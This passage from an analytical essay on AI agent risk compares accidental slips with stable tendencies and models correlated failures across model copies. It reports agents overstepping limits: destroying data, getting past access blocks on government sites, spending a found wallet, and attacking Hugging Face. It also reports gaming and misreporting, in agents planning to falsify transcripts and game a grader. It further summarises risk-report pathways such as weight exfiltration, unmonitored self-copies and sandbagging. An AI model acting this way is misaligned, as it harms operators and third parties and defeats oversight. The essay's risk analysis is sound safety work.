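The same test applies to Anthropic's reasons. Using one agent to check another can fail even if neither has a bad goal. If both agents misread the same odd character in a folder's name, the check is useless for every folder with that character. A shared bad goal would be worse mainly because the checker could then cover for the other agent everywhere, not just in those folders.

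Small harms can also add up without a plan. An agent that tends to skip a slow verification step may do so in thousands of runs and leave a company with a lot of untested code. But to take a step today because it will make something possible next week, an agent needs a goal that lasts from one session to the next, or at least recurs in later sessions.

Training can also hide a tendency that serves no secret aim. If graders notice when an agent skips a test but not when it writes a useless one, training will discourage skipped tests but not useless ones, even though the agent never tried to conceal anything. If an agent changed its methods whenever the graders changed theirs, that would be much harder to explain without a goal.

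A model pursuing a goal is the most likely to choose the worst moment for a harmful action, but recklessness can also make such actions more likely when the stakes are high. The obstacles that tempt a reckless model to break rules are probably more common on difficult jobs that involve valuable, well-protected systems. Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos Preview's occasional disregard for instructions was connected to a hidden goal. Even so, Anthropic thought it possible, though unlikely, that side effects in the most extreme cases could amount to the harms it feared from a misaligned model. For example, the model might work around a security restriction and leave a permanent vulnerability, or avoid a limit on its permissions by setting up a copy of itself outside monitoring.

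So the disposition view doesn't depend on models having bad goals. Any stable tendency can make failures correlate and recur, and some tendencies will do more damage as people give agents harder work. Only deliberate timing and preparation seem to require a goal. thezvi makes a related complaint that Anthropic's August report leaves honest mistakes out of its main misalignment scenario. In thezvi's view, the failures at OpenAI that led up to its agents' hack of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, did mostly incidental harm.

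### If one action is enough

People who hold the reliability view reply that a narrow trigger and a slip are equally dangerous if one action is enough to cause the harm. Over a million independent runs, a company is as likely to lose the only copy of its records with Model A as with Model B. Model A probably wouldn't delete the records again, but that wouldn't undo the loss.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) lends the reply some support. It lists three possible causes of the same catastrophic sabotage. A model might pursue dangerous goals persistently, pursue them occasionally in some situations, or make more innocent mistakes when the stakes are particularly high. The report then concentrates on coherent goals, but the harm the company wants to prevent doesn't require them.

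Evidence about dispositions may also be least useful when one action is enough to cause serious harm. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) were moderately confident that Claude Opus 4 had no consistent, coherent dangerous goals and that it couldn't reliably carry out complex sabotage without detection. Anthropic says in its *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) that its evidence gives strong reassurance about harm that would take long, reliable and undetected work, but less about harm from one-off actions. Good evidence that a model isn't pursuing long-term sabotage therefore doesn't address much of the reliability view's worry.

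The reply refutes the argument that small actions add up, because a single fatal action is enough, but it doesn't refute the argument about opportunities. Whether an action is fatal depends on the run in which it happens. In the example with ten critical runs in a million, a random deletion would have a one in 100,000 chance of hitting a critical run, while an agent that could recognise those runs and was trying to do damage would almost certainly choose one. A company that knows only how often its agent deletes something can't tell these two cases apart. It needs the deletion rate in critical runs, and it may have seen too few of them to measure it.

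## Whether one action is enough for a catastrophe

When a single action can do irreparable damage, a random slip is as dangerous as a deliberate act, so the reliability view is strongest in this case. The disposition view is strongest when the damage takes a series of coordinated harmful actions, because random slips will almost never produce the whole series, but a tendency that drives one of the actions will often drive the rest.

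### Five steps in a row

Suppose the company with the customer records now keeps a separate backup and has an alarm that alerts staff to large deletions. To destroy the records for good, its agent would have to take an administrator's password, use it to open the backup account, delete the backup, switch off the alarm and delete the live records. A well-behaved agent wouldn't take any of these steps. (Routine actions along the way, such as listing files, don't count as steps here, because any agent takes them.)

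Imagine an agent that has a one in 10,000 chance of taking each step by accident, independently of the others. Its chance of taking all five in a run is

(10⁻⁴)⁵ = 10⁻²⁰

Another agent takes such steps only in an unusual situation, which it meets in one run in 10,000. This situation sets off a tendency, and the agent then takes each step with probability 0.9, provided it has taken the ones before. Its chance of taking all five is

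10⁻⁴ × 0.9⁵ ≈ 6 × 10⁻⁵

| Harmful steps needed | Independent slips | One tendency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁴ | 9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 10⁻⁸ | 8.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 3 | 10⁻¹² | 7.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 5 | 10⁻²⁰ | 5.9 × 10⁻⁵ |

At ten million runs a day, all five slips would occur in the same run about once in 27 billion years, while the agent with the tendency would destroy the records about 590 times a day. If one step were enough to destroy the records, the slip-prone agent would do so slightly more often than the other.

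The calculation gives the agent only one chance per run to make each mistake, but a long run may contain many. With 100 chances at each step, the probability of making all five mistakes rises to about 10⁻¹⁰. At ten million runs a day, that would happen about once every three years.

The slips also have to be independent, which is probably the weakest assumption. An agent that mistakes the live system for a test copy may take all five steps in good faith, because wiping a test copy is normal. If this confusion arises at random in one run in 10,000 and leads to each step with probability 0.9, the answer is again 6 × 10⁻⁵, even though the agent has no stable tendency to do harm. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one and destroyed it, and that backups restored only part of the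 data. The huge gap in the table therefore comes from how strongly the steps depend on one another, and either a disposition or a single mistaken belief can create that dependence.

There is some evidence that one harmful step makes the next more likely. An outside partner of Anthropic gave an early version of Claude Mythos Preview an unfinished piece of AI research that already contained small acts of sabotage. The model was more than twice as likely as Claude Opus 4.6 to actively continue the sabotage. Anthropic considers the result relevant but not directly applicable to the risks it was assessing, because the testers had supplied the earlier sabotage.

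For work that has to stay hidden, 0.9 per step looks too high, at least for models of early 2026. SHADE-Arena tests whether a model can complete a secret side task while doing its assigned work. Mythos Preview did this unnoticed in about 3.8% of the transcripts with long written reasoning, where earlier models had almost never succeeded. When the testers told it to try only if it was confident of staying hidden, it attempted only one task and succeeded about 35% of the time. But a reckless agent that doesn't try to hide avoids this difficulty, and Anthropic can't rule out that the model did badly on purpose.

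The calculation also leaves out possible intervention. Suppose a check at every step stops the agent half the time. The chance that the tendency leads to a completed five-step harm falls to about 1.8 × 10⁻⁶, or 1/32 of its previous value, while the chance that it leads to a one-step harm only halves. Harm that takes many steps gives people more chances to stop it, even if the agent is determined.

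### Deleting data

An agent with write access can delete data with one wrong command. Infobae's *Un agente de IA de Claude borra miles de archivos en segundos* (2026) retells a developer's Reddit account of giving 11 repair jobs to the coding agent Claude Code. The first ten went well. The last required it to clear out and rebuild a test folder. But the folder contained 614 links that looked like ordinary folders and pointed to his real work, and the clean-up followed them. In 103 seconds it deleted 48,218 working files, along with about 7,300 it was supposed to delete. It also damaged the stored history he could have used to recover earlier versions, and he had no remote copy. This looks like a slip, since the agent wasn't trying to get around any limit.

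The agent at PocketOS made two mistakes. It used a key it had come across, and it guessed what the storage held. The deletion took nine seconds, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. The law professor, William Baude of the University of Chicago, had asked Claude to update page numbers in some old lecture notes. Claude deleted a year's worth of notes and his current syllabus, but he recovered the files from Dropbox. In October 2026 another developer said that Claude Opus 5.5 had wiped his system drive, possibly because of a syntax error in a command. Life.ru's *«Это же безумие»* reports that he restored about 98% of the data from daily backups.

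The Swedish edition of the television show *The Challenge* fared worse. Sources told the newspaper Aftonbladet that an AI agent had deleted the finished season from the production company's server. The backup also failed, so the producers have to edit the season again from the raw footage. Digital Trends' *A TV show’s entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent* says the broadcast has moved from November 22, 2026 to 2027. The broadcaster blames human factors and the failed backup, and it remains unclear what part an AI agent played.

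Data that has a backup is permanently lost only if the agent deletes it and the backup also fails. If one restoration in 100 fails, independently of the agent's mistake, permanent losses are a hundredth as common as deletions. At PocketOS, one call deleted both the data and the backup, though the cloud provider could still recover the data. The number of steps needed for the same harm therefore depends on how a company arranges its systems, and can range from one at one company to five at another.

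### Secrets, messages and published code

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending in an internal test. It tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health agency, then turned to a government portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that the portal at first blocked some of the agent's requests and that the agent got round the restrictions.

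Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI's email explaining the breach to the Australian agency responsible. The model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public page. It used this to read parts of internal program files and settings, list files, and write and read back a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had deleted anything or seen patient records. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the evidence so far pointed to no broader compromise of the network.

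The agent took at least three wrong steps: it got around a refusal, read internal files and wrote to the server. All three served the same search for an answer, so they weren't independent slips. Staff can remove the test file and repair the flaw, but they can't undo the reading. OpenAI didn't tell the Australian government until 84 days after the breach. If the files had contained passwords and the agent had posted them publicly, a criminal could have used them for nearly three months. A single leak by an agent may be enough for a disaster, because other people can take the remaining steps for their own reasons.

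In October, OpenAI disclosed another case from June, in which a model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from an unnamed government website (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). The site blocked the model's first request, but the model eventually found a way past the access controls. Here too, the harm required several steps, and the model took them because it persisted with its task.

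Some harmful acts don't require a break-in. Anthropic disclosed on October 9 that its agents had sent a false murder tip to police in Philadelphia and submitted a federal form against instructions (Cross, 2026, *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules*). Sending a message is a single step, and a correction may arrive after somebody has acted on the message.

To publish malicious code, an agent has to write it and upload it where others will find it. Other people's computers can then spread the damage without further action by the agent. In July 2026, Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* that a malicious package by Claude Mythos 5 had run on 15 systems. The package was on PyPI, the public library from which programmers install Python code. Removing such a package protects later users but doesn't undo what the code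 has already done.

Quick repair also depends on somebody noticing the action. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that Anthropic missed a fourth incident of this kind in the review that found the first three. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported 19 live-internet actions in 122 runs, or about one for every six runs. Agents reaching outside systems was therefore not rare in these tests. But the count doesn't show how many steps led to each action or whether anyone could reverse it.

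### Money and machinery

An agent that can make payments can lose money in one step. On June 26, 2026, a model in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol family came across a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers hadn't given it, and used the funds for a payment that its task required. Forlini reports that OpenAI found out in September. Any agent that searches public pages could find such a wallet, so the only wrong step was spending the money. A bank can often reverse a mistaken transfer, but someone who sends cryptocurrency normally has to rely on the recipient to return it.

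Larger sums usually have more protection. *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026), a Reuters report in Business Standard, reports that all major US banks use AI agents, including for payments and transactions. Several have restricted which systems their own agents can access and blocked their access to passwords. No bank had suffered an incident of this kind by late November 2026. These limits add steps between an ordinary mistake and a serious loss, and an agent with a bad tendency would have to get past each limit in turn.

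Similarly, one wrong command to industrial equipment might open a valve that should stay shut, but engineers often add a separate protective function. If an agent gives a dangerous command in one run in 10,000, and the function meets the strictest IEC 61508 limit of one failure in 10,000 demands and fails independently of the agent, an accident happens in fewer than one run in 100 million. At ten million runs a day, that is fewer than one accident every ten days on average. This calculation doesn't hold if the agent can also switch off the protection. Forlini describes an OpenAI model that set out to look up public data and went on to access and change live internal systems, so developers can't assume that an agent will leave other systems alone.

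### Taking lasting control

Seizing lasting control is much harder in one step. In its April 2026 risk update, Anthropic examined six pathways by which Mythos Preview, working inside the company, might contribute to a later disaster. None of them is a disaster in itself. Anthropic also gave its rough sense of how often the model would have to act and how complex its actions would be.

| Pathway | How often the model would have to act | How complex its actions would be |
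|---|---|---|
| Doing poor work throughout safety research | Very often, but not so often that it looks unusual | Each act could be quite simple |
| Undermining selected pieces of safety research | Rarely, at well-chosen moments | It would have to change important results without arousing suspicion |
| Planting backdoors in code for future misaligned models | Possibly many times | It would need strategic thinking, great skill at avoiding alarms, or both |
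| Poisoning the training data of future models | Often enough to produce more data than fits in one transcript | It would have to supply enough bad data to work, but not enough to be noticed |
| Copying a model's weights (the numbers that define it) to an outside server and running it there | A small number of highly suspicious acts, then sustained work | Getting out would take considerable planning, and staying in operation might be beyond its abilities |
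| Keeping an unmonitored copy of itself running inside Anthropic | One successful launch, then consistent effort | It would have to get round safeguards and then avoid giving itself away |

Random slips could hardly produce most of these. A model that wrote one bad training example by accident wouldn't give its successor a hidden goal. Doing poor work is different because each act looks like an ordinary error. But to do serious harm, the errors would have to be frequent and concentrated in safety research, and Anthropic expects its researchers would notice, since they pay close attention to the quality of the model's work.

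Undermining selected research takes the fewest actions. Anthropic thinks an unusual context could plausibly lead the model to attempt this occasionally, though probably not at the most damaging moments.

Even a model with a harmful goal might struggle to act rarely on purpose. Anthropic tested whether its models could perform a harmless action at a specific low rate, as a model might do to escape detection in an audit. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 succeeded when the prompt contained an obvious source of random numbers or when the testers explained how to generate randomness. In more realistic conditions without such help, all the models stopped performing the action. Anthropic takes this as some evidence that Mythos Preview couldn't carry out a "rare action" strategy. But a model doesn't need this skill to cause harm through a slip or through a tendency that an unusual situation sets off.

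Recklessness weakens the argument that these pathways require a long, secret plan, because an extreme workaround could have side effects that amount to one of the pathways. Anthropic thinks that if Mythos Preview ever left a vulnerability in its code, it would most likely do so to get past a technical obstacle. Similarly, if it ever tried to copy weights to an outside server, Anthropic thinks this would most likely be a workaround on a difficult, long-running task. The model doesn't seem to want to launch an unmonitored copy of itself, but Anthropic finds this only weakly reassuring because a copy could help with some tasks. For the other five pathways, it finds the model's apparent lack of desire to pursue them moderately reassuring. Poisoning training data is different because it doesn't seem to help with any ordinary task.

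An experimental agent called ROME did something that resembles a small part of this. It left its test environment and mined cryptocurrency on graphics processors set aside for its own training, without being told to, according to Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment*. Taking computing power is still a long way from lasting control. Anthropic has no evidence that an unmonitored copy of Mythos Preview, launched to finish some task, would go on to do further harm. It also expects a reckless model wouldn't try to hide its actions. So one reckless act could open a pathway to disaster, but a disaster would usually require more harmful steps, which monitors would have a fairly good chance of catching.

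Agents can carry out long sequences of actions, though. Hugging Face, quoted by Cyber Daily, said the July 2026 attack on it involved "many thousands of individual actions". OpenAI now says that, without sufficient safeguards, its models are persistent and collaborative enough to find and exploit weaknesses in several computer systems. The need for many steps protects well against accidents, but it no longer protects much against capable agents that keep working towards the same end.

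### An inventory of irreversible actions

So far, one or two wrong steps have been enough to make people lose months of work, but none of the incidents above came close to a catastrophe for society. This could mean that such a catastrophe takes many steps, or that few agents have had the access to cause one in a single step. A list of the irreversible actions that deployed agents can take would help distinguish between these explanations.

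For each action, the inventory would need to record which agents can take it, how many wrong steps they would need, how much damage it could do, and who could reverse it and how quickly. ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* lists places to start, including coding assistants that can change shared code, security agents that can alter user accounts, and agents connected to email or finance systems. Banks already have to record which systems an agent accessed, what it did, and whether a person approved. Companies could combine such records to estimate how many runs come within one step of an irreversible action, and to decide where an agent should have to ask for confirmation.

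Incident reports can't replace this. Manifold Security, a cybersecurity company, compiled a ledger of 59 public incidents in which agents took harmful actions that their operators didn't intend. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that fewer than a quarter of the disclosures fully explained the root cause and only 12% gave the exact model and version. Without knowing the cause, it is hard to tell whether three wrong steps were separate accidents or the result of one tendency. The ledger also leaves out harmful actions that agents could take but haven't yet.

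Developers could run an experiment to estimate how the steps depend on one another. They could copy a company's systems into a safe environment, start an agent just after a first wrong step, and count how often it takes the next one. If it usually stopped or asked for help, harm that takes several steps would be much less likely than the 0.9 in the calculation implies. If it usually carried on, the developers would need to know why. But the experiment wouldn't help with irreversible actions that the inventory lists as a single step away. The company would have to make that step extremely rare or remove the agent's access.

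## Whether copies of a model fail together even without a bad goal

When a developer runs thousands of copies of a model at once, the damage depends on how often each copy fails and whether they fail together. One of Anthropic's four reasons for expecting more harm from coherent misalignment is that agents with the same bad goal can't be relied on to check one another. But copies can also make the same mistake without having a bad goal, and failing together isn't always worse than failing separately.

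### The expected number of failures

Suppose 10,000 companies each use a copy of the same agent, and each copy has a one in 10,000 chance of deleting its company's records this year. If the copies fail independently, the chance of at least one deletion is about 63%, and the chance of a hundred or more is below 10⁻¹⁵⁰. If instead the only possible cause is a faulty software notice that every copy would read, there is a one in 10,000 chance that all the copies delete their companies' records, and otherwise none do.

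On average, one copy fails in both cases. Let Xᵢ be 1 if copy i fails and 0 if it doesn't. For n copies that each fail with probability p,

E[X₁ + X₂ + … + Xₙ] = E[X₁] + E[X₂] + … + E[Xₙ] = np

The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, even when the terms depend on one another. So correlation can't change the expected number of failures as long as each copy's own probability stays the same. It can change the expected harm, if harm isn't proportional to the number of failures:

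| How much harm the failures do | Expected harm if copies fail independently | Expected harm with one common cause |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million per failure | $1 million | $1 million |
| $1 million for the first failure, nothing for the rest | about $632,000 | $100 |
| $1 million, but only if at least 100 copies fail | practically nothing | $100 |
| $1 million times the square of the number of failures | about $2 million | $10 billion |

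The first row fits companies that have nothing to do with one another. The second fits a secret that every copy knows, because the first leak does nearly all the damage. The last two rows are closer to the situation of hospitals in one region, which can take each other's patients if one hospital loses its records but not if all of them do.

Beaumaster and Schrater (2026) prove a general version of this in *Smart Alone, Blind Together*. Errors that tend to occur together lower the expected damage if an extra error does less damage when others have already happened, and raise it if an extra error does more. In their example, two beliefs are each wrong 20% of the time. A team that needs both to be right fails 36% of the time if the errors are independent, but 20% of the time if the beliefs are always wrong together. A team that needs just one to be right fails 4% of the time if the errors are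 independent, and 20% of the time if they always occur together.

Correlation therefore does the most damage where people rely on redundancy, such as a second agent that checks the first.

### The beta-factor model

Reliability engineers often estimate this damage with the beta-factor model. It divides a system's failures into those that affect it alone and those that hit every redundant system at once. If p is the probability that one system fails, and β is the share of its failures that have a common cause, two systems fail together with a probability of about

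βp + ((1 − β)p)²

Suppose two systems each fail once in 1,000 uses, and a tenth of each system's failures are shared with the other. The shared failures then occur once in 10,000 uses, while the remaining failures coincide by chance less than once in a million uses. An engineer who assumed the failures were independent would multiply the two rates and get one in a million, which is too low by a factor of about 100.

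Adding a third system hardly helps. If failures were independent, all three systems would fail together once in a billion uses, but the shared failures still occur once in 10,000. To keep joint failures of two systems within twice the independent rate, β would have to be about one in a thousand or lower.

*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (Liu, Kong and Pei, 2026) uses a similar model for groups of AI agents that vote. With probability ρ, all the agents in a group are right or wrong together, and otherwise they err independently. With p = 0.001 and ρ = 0.1, this model gives almost the same joint failure rate as the beta-factor model. Liu and colleagues tested their theory mainly in simulations that share its assumptions, so ρ still has to be measured in real agents.

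### Shared weights, shared inputs and hard tasks

Copies of a model have the same weights, but this alone doesn't make them fail together. Suppose a model has a fixed pattern of P(harm | x), the probability of harm in each situation x, and each copy samples its own output. If two copies face situations drawn independently, they both do harm with probability r², where r is the model's rate. If they face the same situation, the probability is

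Σₓ P(x) × P(harm | x)²

For Model A, which slips at random, this is also r². For Model B, which almost always does harm in a few situations, it is close to r. (A developer who doesn't know the pattern faces a further dependence, since a fault in training would raise the rate for every copy at once.)

The beta-factor example corresponds to a mixture of the two. A model might always fail on one input in 10,000, and fail at random about nine times in 10,000 on the rest. It would fail about once in 1,000 times overall, and a tenth of its failures would be like Model B's. Two copies given the same input would therefore fail together about once in 10,000 times.

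For two different models, the square in the formula becomes the product of their separate probabilities of harm. If some situations are hard for both models, the models will fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, even if they share no weights. Only the dependence beyond this comes from shared weights. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "monoculture collapse" for cases where agents built on similar models fail on the same inputs.

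### What the studies of shared errors found

Two systems can share many errors without sharing any weights. In *Harnessing Disagreement*, McDonnell, Singh and colleagues (2026) built a system with three agents to sort network alerts by severity. Two agents made predictions, and the third combined their predictions and decided when to call in a person. One predictor was a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and the other compared each alert with the five most similar ones in its training data, so neither was a language model.

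On 82,332 test cases, one predictor was wrong 19.3% of the time and the other 19.7%. Both were wrong in 13.4% of cases, 3.53 times the 3.8% expected if their errors were independent. The predictors used different methods but the same features and training data. The result is therefore good evidence that shared inputs and hard cases lead predictors to fail together, but it doesn't show whether shared weights do.

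The ratio of 3.53 is much smaller than the factor of 100 in the beta-factor example because the errors were so common. With error rates near 20%, the ratio couldn't have gone much above five. If systems that fail once in 1,000 uses had the same correlation, they would fail together about 600 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. But nobody has shown that the correlation stays the same for rare failures.

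The study also shows how shared errors can make a common safeguard fail, which is asking a person to review a case when two agents disagree. The system in the study chose the more severe label whenever its two predictors disagreed. It still made dangerous mistakes, rating some alerts as less severe than they were, and the predictors had agreed on 90.6% of these. When the researchers made the random forest stronger, it became slightly more accurate, but the two predictors also disagreed less and their errors became more correlated.

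*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) compared the answers of 67 language models from 21 providers. All 67 were wrong on the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems (5.2%), so no vote among them could have got these right. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of language models predicted that all of them would fail on only about 2% of problems.

Testing systems in pairs doesn't show how often the whole group fails together. Suppose three systems each fail half the time, and any two fail together a quarter of the time, as they would if their failures were independent. All three might still fail together a quarter of the time, or never. A developer who tests agents only in pairs could badly underestimate the chance that they all fail.

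Chen's estimate rests on only 17 problems, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.0% to 8.1%. The pool also included small, weak models, so the estimate mainly shows that some problems are hard for every model. An error in the answer key would produce the same pattern. In a smaller comparison of 15 models, errors were only slightly more correlated within a provider's family of models than between providers. The correlations were 0.53 within families and 0.46 between providers on a mixture of tests, and 0.40 and 0.38 on a harder one. Most of the correlation in these tests therefore didn't depend on models having the same maker.

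Measuring what shared weights add requires changing the model while keeping the job the same. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) did this across 18,000 missions in which one agent handed its work to another. An agent failed if it broke any hard rule in its contract, and such rules can include limits on tools and spending. When both agents were copies of the same small Mistral model, then of the missions on which at least one failed, both failed on 90.0%.

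Some of this association may come from the first agent passing its mistake on to the second. But replacing the second agent with a different model weakened the association in all six comparisons, which is hard to explain unless sharing a model matters. Bhardwaj and colleagues also expected a further drop when the different model came from another vendor, but they found none. The six comparisons are the best evidence here that copies fail together because they are copies, and the failures measured are closer to harmful conduct than wrong answers in mathematics are.

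Some models also resemble each other more than others do. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) had 38 models answer open-ended prompts, then measured how much space a file-compression program saved by compressing two models' answers together rather than separately. Roughly speaking, the saving is larger when the two sets of text share more structure. They then compared the same models' wrong answers on ten other benchmarks. After correcting for chance, agreement on wrong answers was about half as strong among the least similar pairs as among the most similar. The association was weak once the researchers controlled for the models' ability and the meaning of their answers, but it went in the same direction on all ten benchmarks.

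### Better models can share more of their errors

Beaumaster and Schrater tested copies of language models in games, including Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and depend on hints. The copies had to work out facts about their teammates, such as which convention a player used for hints. If one copy misread a teammate, another could make up for it, provided it hadn't made the same mistake.

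| | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One copy misreads a teammate | 32% | 11% |
| All three copies misread the same teammate | 16% | 9% |
| All three would do so if errors were independent | 3.4% | 0.15% |

Claude Opus 5.5 made about a third as many mistakes as GPT-5.4-mini, but the chance that all three copies made the same mistake was more than half as high. When one copy of GPT-5.4-mini was wrong, all three were wrong about half the time. For Claude Opus 5.5, the figure was about 82%. Better models made many fewer of the errors that another copy could correct, and most of their remaining errors were ones that every copy made.

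This result doesn't require the copies to share a hidden goal. An ambiguous move can mislead all of them because they all see it and interpret it in much the same way. Beaumaster and Schrater found a milder version of this pattern in people.

Of the study's 73 preregistered predictions, 48 held and 21 failed. For example, the researchers had predicted that shared errors would help a team that loses as soon as it makes one mistake, but the benefit and the harm cancelled out. They correctly predicted the main finding for the Claude models, but chose the analysis of GPT-5.4-mini's shared errors only after seeing the data.

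All these studies measure failures that are far more common than one in a million. As common mistakes disappear, the ones that remain may come mostly from unusual inputs, in which case copies will share them, or from unlucky draws that almost never happen twice. Angell and colleagues' finding about reworded requests suggests that unusual inputs matter a lot, but it concerned harmful requests rather than ordinary work.

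People who hold the reliability view can treat a joint failure as a single event and limit its rate and severity as they would for any other event. But to estimate that rate, they need to know how P(harm | x) varies between situations.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The most detailed independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged.

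From July 7, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. In an estimated 30 to 40% of the programs, the specified weakness doesn't allow this.

OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but they all installed software through the same internal repository. Late on July 8, an agent with an impossible task discovered that it could create folders there and that other agents could read the folders' names. It used a folder name to ask for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had used this message board.

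Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything, but most of them didn't think this would let them pass. They had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that a grader would check their transcripts to see how they had got the flag. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the calculated flags would have been enough. Because they expected a check, hundreds of agents joined projects to swap the target programs for easier ones, falsify their own transcripts or find out how the scoring worked.

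The attack grew out of these projects. On July 10, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the open internet and posted them on the board. Early the next morning, it found that it could make Hugging Face's server reveal unrelated files by uploading a dataset. Another agent did the same and posted instructions. The share of agents on the board that took part in the attack then rose from about 20% to more than 90%. That afternoon, an agent ran its own commands on Hugging Face's servers, and others spread through the company's systems.

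About 700 agents took part. Many, including all the main coordinators, stopped running early on July 12 for reasons METR couldn't establish. Hugging Face shut out the rest on July 13.

METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked. It had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed interest in the scorer, 89 in solutions or other agents' transcripts, and 21 in helping other agents. OpenAI had said in July that the agents broke in to steal solutions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

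The agents didn't mistake the attack for part of their assignment. One of them reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." At least one refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. METR found three to six agents that considered alerting a person and none that did.

There was far too much text for three people to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, which limits METR's findings. About 5% of the attacking agents ran on that same model, and nearly all the others ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. METR noticed that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and in one case it did not say explicitly that an agent had been deceptive. Errors that GPT-5.6 Sol shares with the attacking agents are the hardest for this kind of check to catch.

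### A disposition, a common input or contagion

So many agents may have taken part in the attack because they had the same tendency, because they were in the same situation, or because the conduct spread from one to another.

The agents' shared situation certainly played a part. Many of them had impossible tasks, they used the same repository, and they drew the same wrong conclusion from the same paper. But this can't be the whole explanation. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents and divided them evenly among the programs, at least 6,000 would have had an impossible task, five times as many as ever used the board.

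There is also good evidence of a tendency. According to OpenAI, its agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. On July 6, OpenAI replaced the repository, which erased the messages on an earlier board. By July 8, agents had built at least two new boards, and the agent that started the main one didn't know about the other. These agents hadn't learned the idea from each other's messages, so contagion can't explain why it kept coming back. It recurred when the circumstances did, as expected of a disposition in this sense.

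The decision to attack Hugging Face looks more like contagion. One agent found the credentials and the first way in, and hundreds joined within hours of reading about it. Nothing METR describes suggests that many of them would have attacked the site on their own. Contagion still requires agents that are willing to join, and more than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours joined quickly. These agents had already spent hours looking for ways to cheat, so they may not be typical of the model.

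The result about expected failures also doesn't apply when failures are contagious, because it assumes that each copy's probability of failing stays the same. Suppose each of 1,000 agents has a one in 1,000 chance of starting an attack. If they can't communicate, the expected number of attackers is one. If they can, and each agent joins an attack it hears about with probability 0.9, the chance that an attack starts is still 63%, but the expected number of attackers is about 570. A test of isolated agents would measure the chance of starting an attack but not the much larger chance of joining one.

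Agents can also restrain each other through the same channel. One agent asked on the board whether it might email the owner of a private dataset. Another objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to get access), and the first agent dropped the idea.

The attack probably needed three things: a common situation that led many agents to look for a way to cheat, a tendency that made them willing to ignore limits, and the board that turned one agent's discovery into an attack by hundreds. Most of what the agents did fits recklessness, since they were trying to pass the test they had been given, and the attack doesn't show that they had a long-term goal of doing harm.

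But some agents risked or gave up their own chance of passing to get information for the others, which goes beyond finishing an assigned task. One researcher told METR that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases. If that explains their behavior, training for a useful skill helped produce the attack. METR had agreed with OpenAI not to investigate how training led to the behavior, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

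### Experiments that would separate the causes

Researchers could rerun the ExploitGym tasks in a sealed copy of the original systems and change one condition at a time. If agents that can't communicate almost never attack an outside site, the attack reached its scale because agents influenced one another. If agents with solvable tasks ignore the board, the impossible tasks mattered most. If other developers' models read the same messages and decline to join, the cause lies in OpenAI's models rather than in the situation. The split between the two models in July can't settle this last question, because OpenAI hasn't published how many agents it launched on each.

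The main obstacle is access. OpenAI says it has deactivated and encrypted the research model, and that even its own researchers can't use it. METR has called on AI companies to investigate the motives behind the most serious incidents and how training and deployment produced them. It would like independent researchers to carry out these investigations, or at least review them.

Developers could test whether copies share rare harmful actions as well as ordinary mistakes by giving the same situations to pairs of copies and to pairs of different models. If each copy fails once in 1,000 runs and a tenth of those failures are shared, 100,000 paired runs would produce about ten joint failures, compared with 0.1 if the copies failed independently. If each copy fails once in a million runs, with the same share, ten joint failures would take about 100 million paired runs.

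Starting from failures that have already happened would take much less work. A developer could rerun each one 100 times, as in the comparison of Model A and Model B, then repeat this with several other models. If only copies of the original model repeat the harmful action, the cause is probably in its weights. If the other models repeat it too, the situation probably misleads models in general.

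## Whether today's rare failures are accidents or signs of a tendency

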